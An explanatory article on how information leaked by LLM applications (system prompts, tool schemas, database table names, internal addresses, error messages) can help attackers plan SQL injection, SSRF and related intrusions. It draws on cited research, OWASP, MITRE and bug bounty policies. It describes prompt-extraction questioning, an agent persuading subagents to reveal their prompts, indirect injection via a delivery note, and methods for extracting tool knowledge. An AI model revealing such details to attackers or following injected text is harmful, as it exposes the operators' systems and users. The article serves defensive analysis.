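# How information disclosed by a language model can serve as reconnaissance for attacks on connected infrastructure

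## LLM applications, the systems behind them, and reconnaissance

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM application is a product that uses an LLM to answer users and, often, to call other software on their behalf, for instance to look up an order or change a booking. The databases, internal services, networks and cloud accounts that the application can reach are its connected infrastructure. Developers have to describe parts of that infrastructure to the model so that it can use them, and the model's answers sometimes include pieces of the description. An attacker can collect those pieces while choosing or preparing an attack. This kind of information gathering is called reconnaissance.

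*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 105 studies on LLMs and web security, distinguishes several kinds of LLM application: assistants inside browsers, models that developers call over the internet as a service, and business software such as customer service chatbots. One product often combines these. The user interacts only with the web page, while several more layers of software run behind it.

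### One request, from question to answer

As a hypothetical example, a parcel company has a support assistant on its website. The company's database runs on PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source system, and has tables for shipments, customers and staff notes. The assistant can use this database, search the company's help pages and guidelines, and call an internal tariff service that calculates prices and accepts requests only from inside the company's network. A customer types a tracking number and asks where the parcel is and what it would cost to redirect it to Norway.

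The application assembles the model's input before the model generates any text. The input starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions on tone, refunds and the use of tools. The tool schemas come next and describe what each tool does and which inputs it takes. The schema for the shipment lookup might consist of a name, a sentence on the tool's purpose and one required input, the tracking number. The customer's message follows the schemas. The application also performs retrieval, searching the documents for passages on redirection and adding the best matches to the input.

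The model requests data by producing a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The model cannot open a database connection itself, so ordinary program code reads the call, builds a database query from it and sends the query to PostgreSQL under the application's own account. The database returns a row, and the application appends this tool result to the model's input and runs the model again. The model then produces a second call, this time to the tariff service. Once the price comes back, the model answers that the parcel is in Hamburg and that redirecting it costs 14 euros.

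| Part | In the parcel example | Does the model receive it? | Does the customer normally see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions on tone, refunds and tools | Yes | No |
| Tool schemas | Names, purposes and inputs of the three tools | Yes | No |
| User message | The question and tracking number | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieved documents | Passages on redirection | Yes | Sometimes, as a link or quotation |
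| Tool call | A lookup of the tracking number | The model writes it | No |
| Tool result | A row from the shipments table, then a price | Yes | Only what the answer repeats |
| Answer | Location and cost | The model writes it | Yes |
| Database password | Kept with the program code | No, in a sound design | No |

The model generates its answer from one long text that contains the developer's instructions, a company guideline, a database row and the customer's question. A column name and a delivery date are both just text in this input, and the model can reproduce either. The developer can tell the model to withhold some of it, but that instruction is itself more text in the same input. The password does not have to be in that input, because the code that runs the tool can use it without passing it to the model.

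Real applications can have many more components. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an investment assistant for its tests in 2025 from three cooperating agents, which are programs in which a model plans and chooses its own tool calls to pursue a goal. One agent talked to the user and assigned tasks to the others. The second had a search engine and a web page reader, and the third had the portfolio database, a source of stock prices and a tool that runs program code. Users could talk only to the first agent, but they could ask it to forward questions to the other two. Each agent had its own instructions and tool schemas, so users could ask about three sets of hidden text.

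### Reconnaissance and its place before an intrusion

MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains widely used public catalogues of attack methods and software flaws, defines reconnaissance as the active or passive gathering of information that can support the targeting of a victim. The attacker may use the results to plan the first entry, to decide what to go after once inside, or to guide further reconnaissance. Most of the reconnaissance methods MITRE lists don't involve a chatbot. Attackers scan blocks of internet addresses, read the victim's website and its employees' social media profiles, search public code repositories, or buy data from others. Vulnerability scanning is the clearest example of how mundane details can be useful, because the attacker checks whether a machine's software and version match a known exploit, which is a ready-made way of using a particular flaw.

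MITRE's list of an intruder's aims starts with reconnaissance, followed by acquiring resources such as servers or accounts, and then initial access. "Discovery", the attempt to work out the victim's environment from within, comes much later. A support assistant blurs this order somewhat. Someone questioning it has only the access that any customer has, but the assistant's input may hold table names and internal addresses that an intruder would otherwise have to break in to read. The questions may also pass for ordinary customer traffic, unlike a scan of the company's address range.

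The entry *Discover LLM System Information* in ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, fits this case more closely. It describes an attacker who looks for the system prompt, for characters with a special meaning to the model, or for keywords that point to the application's functions. The attacker may find them in a configuration file or draw them out by talking to the model. According to the entry, this information helps the attacker understand what the system can do and write malicious prompts. Another entry, *System Instruction Keywords*, adds that function names can help an attacker make the model call the tools attached to it. Both entries are about manipulating the model. For an attacker mainly interested in the parcel company's database, the name of the shipment tool may also show what kind of system is behind the tool.

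Much of the literature on these attacks deals with prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. But Unit 42 found that loosely written instructions left agents open to exploitation even without explicit injection, so an attacker may only need to ask the assistant a plain question about its tools.

Attackers also use language models for tasks such as writing scanning programs or examining a stranger's servers for flaws. That is a separate subject, because the model is gathering facts about another system, and the victim may not run an LLM application at all. When the parcel assistant names its own database tables, the application is disclosing facts about itself. The company can limit such disclosures by changing what the assistant receives, but it has no such control over the models that attackers run.

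### SQL injection, SSRF and the metadata service

Programs use SQL to query databases such as PostgreSQL. SQL injection becomes possible when a program builds a query from outside input without neutralising characters that have a special meaning in SQL. The database may then interpret the input as part of the command instead of as data, as MITRE's *CWE-89* explains. A successful attacker can read or change the database's contents. In some cases the attacker can also issue commands to the operating system, according to *SQL Injection* by OWASP, a community project on web application security. The weakness is old, but MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) still ranks it second. At the parcel company, the shipment tool would have this weakness if its code pasted the tracking number straight into a query. To exploit it, the attacker would have to get the model to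 pass on a doctored number.

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) makes a server send requests to addresses that the attacker cannot reach directly. MITRE's *CWE-918* describes a server that fetches a web address received from elsewhere without making sure that the request goes to the expected destination. Because the request comes from the server, it may get past a firewall that would have stopped the attacker. MITRE rates the weakness "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning products, which may be because so many of them include a tool for reading web pages. The parcel assistant would have the same problem if its tariff tool took the service's address as an input and accepted any address that the model filled in.

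A metadata service is an address inside a cloud machine that supplies the machine's configuration and temporary credentials. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers one so that customers need not store permanent keys on their machines, according to its *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*. Only software on the machine can reach the service, but an attacker can use server-side request forgery (SSRF) to make that software send requests for them. AWS has since added a second version that requires the software to open a session first. Based on its analysis of real flaws, AWS says this protects against the vast majority of SSRF vulnerabilities.

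### Technical details and credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that gives access to a system. A technical detail is a fact about how a system is built, such as a database type, table name, internal address or software version, and does not give access by itself.

If the parcel assistant discloses the password to its database account, anyone with a network route to the database can log in without exploiting a software flaw. If it discloses only that the database is PostgreSQL and has a table of staff notes, an attacker learns which dialect of SQL to write and which table to target, but still has to find a way in, and there may be none if the shipment tool handles its input properly. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* makes a similar distinction, describing the database type as information that helps attackers target SQL injection and leaked credentials as something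 they can use directly. The company can also replace a leaked password the same day, but it would make no sense to switch database systems just because the name of the current one leaked.

MITRE counts collecting either as reconnaissance, but it files credentials under information about identities, software versions under information about machines, and the layout of the network under a third heading. These details often appear together. A connection string, the line of configuration that tells a program how to reach its database, commonly contains the server's address and the account name next to the password. AWS's *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance* lists the machine's private network address and the names of its security groups alongside temporary credentials among the data available from the metadata service.

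A detail can function as a credential when the system behind the model fails to check who is making the request. In one of Unit 42's tests, the attacker gave the assistant the number of another user's transaction, and the assistant fetched the record because the tool never compared the number with the requester's identity. The distinction between such details and credentials therefore holds only if the connected infrastructure enforces its own access rules. If it does not, a customer number or an internal address can be as damaging as a password.

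### What different kinds of evidence can show

The evidence for this danger varies widely in strength, and some of it is reasoning about how an attack could work. Singh and colleagues, for example, describe a hypothetical bank chatbot whose hidden instructions cover internal service routes and the rules for account actions. An attacker extracts parts of these instructions through repeated questioning, then uses them to get around the bank's safeguards. Each step is plausible, and the scenario helps identify where a defender might interrupt the attack. But it isn't evidence of how many banks write such instructions or whether the safeguards would have failed.

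Laboratory experiments measure how often a single step of an attack works. Researchers choose the models and defences and repeat each attempt many times. They also know the true system prompt or database schema (the names, columns and data types of the tables), so they can check the model's output against it. Models can confabulate, for example by giving a plausible name for a database table that does not exist. An attacker outside the laboratory does not have the true prompt or schema for comparison, so an experiment's success rate may overstate what the attacker can do with the output.

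Unit 42 ran nine attack scenarios against two versions of its investment assistant, each built with a different open-source toolkit. Three scenarios only collected information: the list of agents, their instructions and their tool schemas. Others reached a private server, a cloud access token and other users' transactions. One scenario assumed that the attacker already knew a tool's name and schema. The tests are good evidence that the steps of such an attack can work together, but poor evidence of how common the weaknesses are, because Unit 42 built the target, including its flaws. Unit 42 is also part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks.

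Researchers can measure how often disclosure and probing occur outside the laboratory by counting the live applications that reveal their instructions, or by recording the requests that reach a decoy server. These measurements don't establish how often attacks succeed, because a service can be exposed without being compromised, and a probe may have gained the sender nothing.

Only a case report can establish that somebody broke into a working system. Victims and security firms write these reports, often from incomplete logs, and decide which incidents to publish. Even a detailed report may not show whether the disclosed information made a difference. For example, an intruder who learned from the parcel assistant that there is a table called "customers" could have guessed that. Counting the disclosure as a cause would require knowing what the intruder did with the name and whether the attack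 would have failed without it.

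## How technical details reach the model's output

A language model processes its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates from the whole input so far how likely each possible next token is. The application adds one of the likely tokens to the sequence, and the calculation repeats until the answer is complete. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) formally describes the input as a trusted text *s* followed by an untrusted text *u*, with a single function *E* that turns every token of both into the numbers the model works with. *E* converts the word "shipments" the same way whether the developer or a customer wrote it.

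Applications use special tokens to mark where each part of the model's input, such as the system prompt, a user message or a tool result, begins and ends. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that model families use quite different tokens for the same roles. But the markers are tokens too, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) points out, so an attacker can imitate them. Developers also train models to give the system prompt priority, which makes some continuations less likely without ruling them out. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls labels and delimiters useful engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary.

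The parcel company's PostgreSQL database can check whether an account has permission to read a table before returning a row. The model has no equivalent check for each sentence of its input, so its calculation doesn't establish whether this customer may learn the address of the tariff service. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component that someone with fewer privileges can induce to act on their behalf. Here, the customer could induce the assistant to disclose parts of its input that the customer can't read directly.

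A developer can't assume that any part of a model's input is safe from disclosure. Training and instructions make many disclosures rare, but how rare varies a lot between models.

### Instructions and tool schemas

The system prompt is the most direct route, because developers put into it whatever the model needs to know. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorted 150 system prompts into five levels of complexity. The simplest described a persona in about 100 tokens. The commercial prompts among them could run to 4,000 tokens or more and combined roles, output formats, tools, reasoning steps and safety rules. The parcel assistant's prompt might state the largest refund the assistant can grant without a human, the internal address of the tariff service and how long to wait before retrying it. OWASP gives similar examples,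 including a bank's daily transaction limit and a note that administrators can modify user records.

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line programming agent, for its system prompt and received 6,973 tokens of instructions. Claude Code's subagents, which are helper agents with their own prompts, at first refused the same request. The researchers then told Claude Code to use an extraction strategy, and it persuaded the subagents to disclose their prompts. The recovered text identified a subagent that could only read files and specified which operations another had to avoid in Git, a system for tracking changes to code.

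Tool schemas may sit inside the system prompt or next to it. A developer might describe the shipment lookup as a tool that reads the `shipments` table in PostgreSQL. The model does not need these details, because ordinary program code builds the query, but it can repeat them if they are in the description. The tariff tool's schema could reveal more. If it lists the service's address as an input, an attacker who sees it learns that the model can choose where a request goes, which is the condition for SSRF described earlier.

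### Queries, errors and program environments

Unlike the parcel assistant, some assistants write SQL themselves, particularly those that answer questions about business data. The model then needs all or much of the database schema in its input, and the interface may show the query so that the user can check it. If the parcel company offered such an assistant to shops that want statistics on late deliveries, a single displayed query could reveal the SQL dialect, two or three table names and the columns that link them, even in answer to a legitimate question.

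Interfaces that show reasoning or tool calls can expose details in the same way. Li and colleagues hid both by having a model write its reasoning, tool calls and final answer as separate parts and using a script to pass on only the final answer. An existing extraction attack then recovered less of the system prompt.

Error messages reach the output by a longer path. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to tools. According to its document *Errors*, a tool error returns as an ordinary result with a flag on it, so that the model can read it and recover, while a protocol error never reaches the model. If the parcel company's code passes on the full text of a database failure as a tool error, the model receives whatever the database or its connecting software wrote. That might include the name of a missing column or a table, or the address of a server that did not respond.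 The assistant may then include these details when it explains the failure to the customer, disclosing the kind of information a website's debug page would show.

A tool that runs program code can add details that weren't in the model's input when the conversation started. The program can look up the operating system, the installed packages and their versions, and the files it can access. It can also read environment variables, which are named settings that developers often use for connection strings and keys. The program's output then goes to the model like any other tool result. If the parcel assistant had a code tool for drawing charts of delivery times, how much the assistant could disclose would depend on where the company ran the code. A program on the same machine as the rest of the application might find the database's address, while one in an isolated container with no settings would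 find very little.

### Documents and training data

Retrieval adds text that nobody chose for that conversation. The parcel assistant searches help pages and company guidelines, and someone might add a folder of staff manuals to the same index. One of those manuals explains what to do when the tariff service is down and names the servers to restart. If a customer asks why no price is available, that manual's instructions may be the best match. The search ranks passages by relevance, so unless the company adds a permission filter, it will rank the manual as highly for a customer as for an engineer.

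*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of such a source a user can collect by asking ordinary-looking questions and seeing only the final answers. This is difficult because the agent might call a related tool instead of the intended one, or reduce a detailed question to a general keyword and fetch the same records again. The researchers therefore asked about functions specific to the target tool and reused names and identifiers from earlier answers, which the agent is more likely to keep than long descriptions when it shortens a question. In their tests, this recovered about three quarters of the records on average, provided the attacker had rough descriptions of the other tools. The records were mostly the contents of knowledge sources rather than descriptions of infrastructure, but the same method would extract a server name if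 a record contained one.

Training can also leave details in the model itself. The parcel company might fine-tune its model (train it further) on its old support tickets, in which engineers mention internal hosts. The model could later reproduce a host's name even if the name appears nowhere in the current input, so keeping it out of the system prompt would not prevent this. The name may be useless to an attacker, however, because the host may have been out of service for years. Some of what a model produces about itself clearly comes from training. Zheng and colleagues found that 11 of the 41 commercial models they questioned output the wrong developer's name, most often OpenAI, and they attribute this to text generated by other companies' models in the training data.

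### Copying, paraphrase and inference

In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) count text as leakage if it copies the system prompt exactly or nearly, or has the same meaning, whether it comes from one answer or several. For some technical details, the exact wording matters. If the assistant tells a customer that it checks "our shipping records", the customer learns that such records exist but not that the table is called `shipments`, and a database query needs the exact name. Paraphrasing does not hide facts such as the type of database or the refund limit.

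Models seem to rarely reproduce their prompts exactly. Of the models Zheng and colleagues questioned, only Grok returned actual prompt text with its markup. About two thirds of the recovered prompts contained only a basic identity and some general guidelines.

Similarity of wording is also a poor measure of what the attacker has learned. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an instruction that tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. A version in which the agent must *refuse* both tasks scored 59 on BLEU, a common measure of overlapping wording, while an accurate restatement in a different format scored less than 3.

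Attackers can also infer details from what the assistant does. OWASP considers it almost certain that people who interact with an application can work out many of its guardrails and formatting rules without seeing the wording. The parcel assistant might accept tracking numbers of one length and reject all others, which suggests a rule in the tool schema or the code behind it. It might also give a fixed refusal when asked about staff notes but say it has never heard of a "warehouse diary". The difference suggests that staff notes exist and that somebody wrote a rule about them. A single refusal is much weaker evidence, because a model may decline any question that sounds internal.

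### Ordinary questions about capabilities

A company needs its assistant to be able to tell customers what it can do, and the fullest description of this in the assistant's input is often the set of tool schemas. A customer could ask the parcel assistant what it can look up, what it needs to find a parcel, whether it can see the driver's notes and where its prices come from. The answers might reveal, in that order, the list of tools, the input of the shipment lookup, another data source and a separate tariff service. Real customers ask these questions too, and refusing to answer would annoy them.

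Zheng and colleagues report that 33 of their 41 models complied with a single request to describe themselves. Search assistants such as Perplexity's resisted direct requests but described the scope of their operation when the question avoided terms like "system prompt". Nayan and colleagues explain that such questioning is hard to recognise from individual messages, because a question about guidelines is not malicious in itself and a follow-up about the precise wording could be a request for clarification. The attempt to collect the instructions becomes clear only when the messages are read in sequence.

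### Reconnaissance by an injected prompt

So far the attacker has been the person typing. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in a web page, an email or another source that the application will read while serving somebody else. At the parcel company, a sender could put such text into the delivery instructions for a shipment. The shipment lookup would later return it as part of a database row, and the model would read it in the same sequence as the rest of its input.

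*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks through prompts as malware with seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement and actions on the objective. It places reconnaissance third instead of first, after the prompt has entered the application and got past the model's safety training. The prompt then makes the model search its context for files, other agents, places where instructions could persist and actions that it could trigger. This suits an attacker who plants text on a website without knowing which applications will read it.

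Technical details don't have to reach the attacker to be useful in an attack. The model could find the name of a tool in its own input and use it in the next tool call, while a customer sees a normal answer about a parcel. A filter that inspects only that answer would find nothing to block. Brodt and colleagues, who review defences for the other stages, list none for reconnaissance.

The evidence for the reconnaissance stage is thin so far. Brodt and colleagues examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and marked reconnaissance in only one, an August 2024 demonstration that ended with changes to an SQL table. Ben Nassi co-wrote both that demonstration and the kill-chain paper. The demonstration started from a prompt entered directly, so it does not show that an attacker can use hidden text on a website to explore an unknown application. Brodt and colleagues treat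 the stage as optional because many attackers choose a specific application in advance and write every step into the prompt.

### Confabulation and how attackers check an answer

A model can answer a question about its infrastructure even when its input contains no answer. If the parcel assistant's schemas never mention a table, a request for table names may still produce `customers`, `orders` and `shipments`, because those are likely names for tables in a parcel company's database. Developers also pick predictable names, so an invented name looks like a real one and may be correct. The attacker can't tell from the answer whether the model copied it or guessed it. This limits what the attacker can do with a disclosure and makes it harder to establish afterwards whether a leak took place.

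An obvious way to check an extracted prompt is to ask for it again and compare the answers. Zheng and colleagues repeated the same kind of request several times, tried different kinds of request, and used a second model to score how similar in meaning the answers were. They counted an average score of at least 0.7 as a successful extraction, and all 41 models met that threshold. In tests where the researchers knew the real prompt, agreement between answers correlated strongly (0.94) with similarity to the real prompt, which is a good reason to take consistent answers more seriously than a single one.

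But the answers are not independent, because they all come from the same model. Six of the 11 models that named the wrong developer never gave the right one, however the researchers asked. Their answers were consistent but wrong, presumably because the same training data influenced every answer. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that for models without a published prompt, their score measures agreement rather than accuracy. The researchers also reached these models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, and a model offered this way may have no hidden system prompt. In that case, a stable account of its "instructions" would describe behavior learned in training.

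Answers are also more likely to match on generalities. Most assistants will produce statements about being helpful and avoiding harm, and two such answers will score as similar even if they give different names for the one table an attacker wants. Repeating a question within the same conversation is an even weaker check, because the first answer is now part of the input and the model can copy it. Li and colleagues use this tendency deliberately by feeding each recovered piece of a prompt into the requests for the next. This helps when the early pieces are right, but a false one could affect every later piece.

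An observable effect outside the model's own text is better evidence, because a model can report an action that never took place. If the assistant claims to have a tool that redirects parcels, a customer can redirect one of their own and see whether the public tracking page changes. If it claims that tracking numbers have a certain format, the customer can compare a number in that format with one that isn't. Each test confirms only the part it exercises. A changed tracking page shows that the redirection tool works, but it does not confirm what the assistant said about the database behind it. Such tests also leave more traces in the company's logs than comparing two answers does.

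### Comparison with ordinary information leaks

MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses has long had an entry, CWE-200, for the exposure of sensitive information. Singh and colleagues map two of OWASP's risks for LLM applications, sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage, to this entry. They also draw a parallel with excessive data exposure, in which a web service sends a browser more data than the page needs. A conventional parcel website would have this flaw if it sent the whole shipment record, including the staff note, and relied on the page to hide the note. The parcel assistant has much the same flaw if its lookup returns the whole record and the system prompt tells the model to leave the note out.

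Several of the routes therefore predate LLMs, with the model added as the last step. Even without an LLM, websites have shown customers raw database errors, and search pages have indexed internal manuals. The underlying mistake in these cases is that the software sends information further than necessary.

The model changes how an outsider gets at the information. Every request includes the system prompt and tool schemas, which describe internal functions in readable form, and a customer can ask about them in everyday language, with follow-up questions. The answers are also less predictable. Brodt and colleagues contrast SQL injection, where the same input has the same outcome, with prompt injection, where it may not, and disclosure by a model varies in a similar way. A company that tests its assistant once and sees no table name can't conclude that the next customer won't see one. An attacker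 also has more reason to doubt a table name from an assistant than one from an ordinary error page, which usually reports the actual state of the software that produced it.

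## What a disclosed detail is worth to an intruder

A technical detail such as the table name `shipments` gives an attacker no access by itself, so its worth depends on a weakness behind the model. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) covers eight classes of web attack that can pass through an LLM application, including SQL injection and SSRF. It concludes that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts the model's output, rather than creating the flaw itself.

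### Which decision each detail informs

| Detail | What the attacker can decide with it | Weakness that must exist |
|---|---|---|
| Database type | Which SQL dialect to write | A query that outside input can alter |
| Table name | Which data to go after | The same, plus a database account with the right to read that table |
| Internal address | Where to aim a forged request | A tool that fetches any address it receives, or a foothold inside the network |
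| Software version | Which known exploit to try | An unpatched flaw in that version, within the attacker's reach |
| Tool names and permissions | Which action to make the model request | A tool that doesn't check who is asking |
| Roles and limits | Which account to target and how much to ask for | A rule that only the model enforces, or a process that waves small requests through |

Knowing the database type and table names helps an attacker most when ordinary code builds the query, because the attacker then has to supply SQL that fits it. It helps much less when the model writes the SQL. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a study by Pedro and colleagues in which a model turned a plain-language request for a whole table into a working query, so the attacker didn't have to know the SQL dialect. The main weakness in that study was the database account, which could read every table and run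 any kind of statement.

Some of the internal addresses most useful to an attacker, such as the address of a cloud provider's metadata service, are the same for every customer, so an attacker doesn't need the assistant to disclose them. The address of the parcel company's tariff service is harder to guess because the company chose it.

An attacker who learns which software version a company runs can avoid many failed attempts, but only until the company patches it. Learning that the software is fully patched can also be useful, because the attacker can move on to another target.

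Knowing a tool's name helps an attacker less than it seems to, because a customer can describe an action in ordinary words and the model will pick the tool. Knowing its permissions helps more. An attacker who learns that the shipment tool can change a delivery address as well as read it has a new attack to try, although it works only if the tool's code fails to check that the parcel belongs to the person asking.

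Knowing a limit can be useful to an intruder even when there is no technical flaw. If the assistant can grant refunds of up to 50 euros without human approval, a fraudster who knows the figure can file claims for 49 euros, even if the company's code enforces the limit perfectly. The weakness is in the business process, which lets small claims through without a check.

### The value of a detail as a difference in probability

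A simple way to put a number on all this is to compare the attacker's chance of success with and without the detail:

value of a detail = P(success with the detail) − P(success without it)

"Success" has to mean something specific, such as reading the shipments table before the company notices.

In an example with invented numbers, an attacker suspects that the shipment tool is open to SQL injection and considers 5 database types, 3 positions in the tool's input where the injection might work, and 200 likely table names. Only one combination works, so the attacker may have to try all 3,000 (5 × 3 × 200). If the assistant has disclosed the database type and the table name, only the 3 input positions remain.

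Each attempt, or probe, has a 0.2% chance of alerting the company, which then shuts the attacker out. The chance of staying unnoticed through *n* probes is 0.998 to the power of *n*. This chance is 99.4% after 3 probes and about 0.2% after 3,000.

These two figures are for the longest possible searches, but the attacker will usually find the right combination sooner. If the right combination is equally likely to be at any position in the search, the attacker's chance of reaching it unnoticed is the average of 0.998 to the power of *k* over every position *k* from 1 to *n*. The last column of the table gives this average.

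| What the attacker knows | Combinations left | Chance of staying unnoticed through all of them | Chance of finding the right one unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither detail | 3,000 | 0.2% | 17% |
| Database type | 600 | 30% | 58% |
| Table name | 15 | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| Both | 3 | 99.4% | 99.6% |

The two details together are worth about 83 percentage points by the formula, but their separate values don't add up to this. The database type is worth about 42 points to an attacker who knows nothing else, but only about 1 point to one who already has the table name. A company therefore can't give its details a fixed ranking by sensitivity, because the value of each depends on what has already leaked.

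The value drops to zero if the shipment tool handles its input properly. None of the 3,000 combinations works in that case, so both probabilities are zero, and knowing the table name only shortens the failed search. The value is small if the detail is a guessable default. If the company had called its table `customers` and the attacker had tried that name first, the search would have taken at most 15 probes without any disclosure, and the assistant's help would have added about 1 point.

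The example also assumes that a wrong guess reveals nothing, but real systems often react differently to a wrong dialect than to a wrong table name. An attacker who can confirm each part separately needs at most 5 + 3 + 200 = 208 probes instead of 3,000, and has a 66% chance of staying unnoticed through all of them. Disclosure is therefore worth less against a system whose errors already reveal this much.

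Disclosed details can be useful to an attacker even if they might be wrong. If there is an even chance that the model confabulated both details, they are still worth about half as much as reliable ones, because the attacker can test them with only three probes and go back to the long search if they are wrong.

The assumption about detection matters most. If nobody reads the parcel company's logs, the attacker can try all 3,000 combinations and will succeed even without the disclosed details, so the disclosure only saves time. If the company blocks a customer after 20 malformed requests, an attacker without the details has almost no chance.

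### OWASP's position

OWASP seems to take both sides. It lists the database type as an example of harmful disclosure, but says in the same entry that the system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that its disclosure "does not present the real risk". It sees the risk in what the prompt reveals about the application, such as a password stored in the wrong place or an access check that the developer left to the model.

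The formula partly reconciles the two statements. Knowing the database type helps an intruder only where an injectable query exists, and OWASP says the danger lies in the query. But OWASP also advises developers to keep database names, user roles and permission structures out of the prompt, which would be pointless if disclosing them made no difference. OWASP probably means that developers should fix the weakness first and still avoid disclosing these details.

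OWASP's examples differ in strength, and its bank example overstates what an attacker gains. The prompt in that example contains a daily transaction limit of 5,000 dollars, and OWASP writes that this information lets attackers bypass the controls. Knowing the limit doesn't lift it if the bank's payment software rejects anything above it. If the limit exists only in the prompt, a customer could find that out by asking to transfer 6,000 dollars.

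In a more convincing example, an attacker extracts a prompt that forbids external links and code execution, then writes a prompt injection that overrides those rules and runs code on the server. The rules are the only protection here, so reading them shows the attacker what to override. The attacker could also have found them by trial and error, so extracting the prompt saved at most the effort of that search.

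### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for secrecy

This dispute dates back to at least 1883, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". One reason for the principle is that a key is much easier to replace after a leak than a whole design.

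The parcel company's credentials correspond to the key, and its database type, table names and tool schemas correspond to the design. By Kerckhoffs's standard, the company should assume that attackers know the entire design.

The company still does not have to publish its design. MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses lists the mistake of relying on secrecy as CWE-656, "Reliance on Security Through Obscurity". A company can avoid that mistake by assuming that attackers know its design, and still choose not to disclose it.

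The argument for secrecy as an extra layer is that the company doesn't know whether its shipment tool is injectable. It would repair any flaw it knew about, but perhaps two people have ever read the tool's code, whereas experts can attack a published cipher for years before anyone depends on it. Suppose the company puts the chance of an undiscovered flaw at 5%. In the worked example, the two details would then raise an attacker's chance of success by about 4 percentage points. That increase is small, but hiding a name the model doesn't need takes very little effort.

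However, secrecy can also delay fixes. Developers who believe that nobody outside can see the schema may put off checking the query, and outsiders who might have reported the flaw don't find it. If the company keeps everything in the prompt secret, the assistant is also less useful to customers because it won't describe its own functions. Secrecy seems worthwhile for details that customers have no use for, provided that nobody treats it as a reason to leave a weakness in place.

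### What developers pay for and what they publish

Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws, show which disclosures the company considers worth money. Microsoft has reversed its position on system prompts. Microsoft (2023) originally listed the system prompt among the data whose classification would determine an AI vulnerability's severity. The company's first AI bounty, opened that October, covered findings that revealed Bing's internal workings and prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft announces AI bug bounty program* (2023). Microsoft now states in its severity classification that extracting a service's system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability". It still treats extracting another user's input as a vulnerability, and rates it "important" if the data is confidential.

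Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, pays up to 20,000 dollars for a critical SQL injection or SSRF flaw. It excludes prompts, internet addresses, server names and most stack traces (the lists of program steps that software prints when it fails), so Microsoft normally pays nothing for the kind of detail that would help someone exploit such a flaw. This is close to what the formula recommends for a company that expects to find and fix its weaknesses.

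Microsoft's bounty rules are weak evidence about the risk to a smaller company. Companies write bounty rules to get the reports they want, and prompt extraction is so easy that paying for it would bring in a flood of reports. Microsoft also has staff who test its tools for injection. An attacker could get more use out of the same server name at a company that has never tested for injection.

Google (2023) took a position in between, accepting reports of prompt extraction only when the extracted text contained sensitive information. That wording may no longer apply, because Google has since moved AI reports from its general abuse programme to a dedicated one with revised rules, as its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes. The 2023 test is still the most useful of these policies for the parcel company because it depends on what the prompt contains. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of vulnerabilities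 that expose its proprietary information but doesn't mention system prompts by name, so it is unclear whether they count.

Some developers publish their prompts voluntarily. Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the other versions, including those for chats with web search. xAI put the prompts for its chatbot Grok on GitHub after an incident in May 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The institute found no published prompts from OpenAI or Google DeepMind at the time.

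xAI's stated reason had nothing to do with security. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, quotes a since-deleted post by Igor Babuschkin of xAI, who wrote that the company left its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. Willison also noticed a gap. xAI had blamed a line in the system prompt for antisemitic answers by Grok in July 2025, and that line did not appear in the history of its published prompts.

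These publications are weak evidence that disclosure is harmless for an application with connected infrastructure. A general chatbot's prompt is largely about behavior and product facts, and developers tend to leave out the parts that would interest an intruder. The Future of Life Institute cites a report by Willison that one published prompt lacked the descriptions of the model's tools. A developer can also publish instructions about tone and topics while withholding the name of an internal server.

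### Cheap probing by AI agents

Attackers can now use AI agents for much of the searching. This could make disclosed details less valuable, because an agent may find the table name without the assistant revealing it. In the formula, the chance of success without the detail would move closer to the chance with it.

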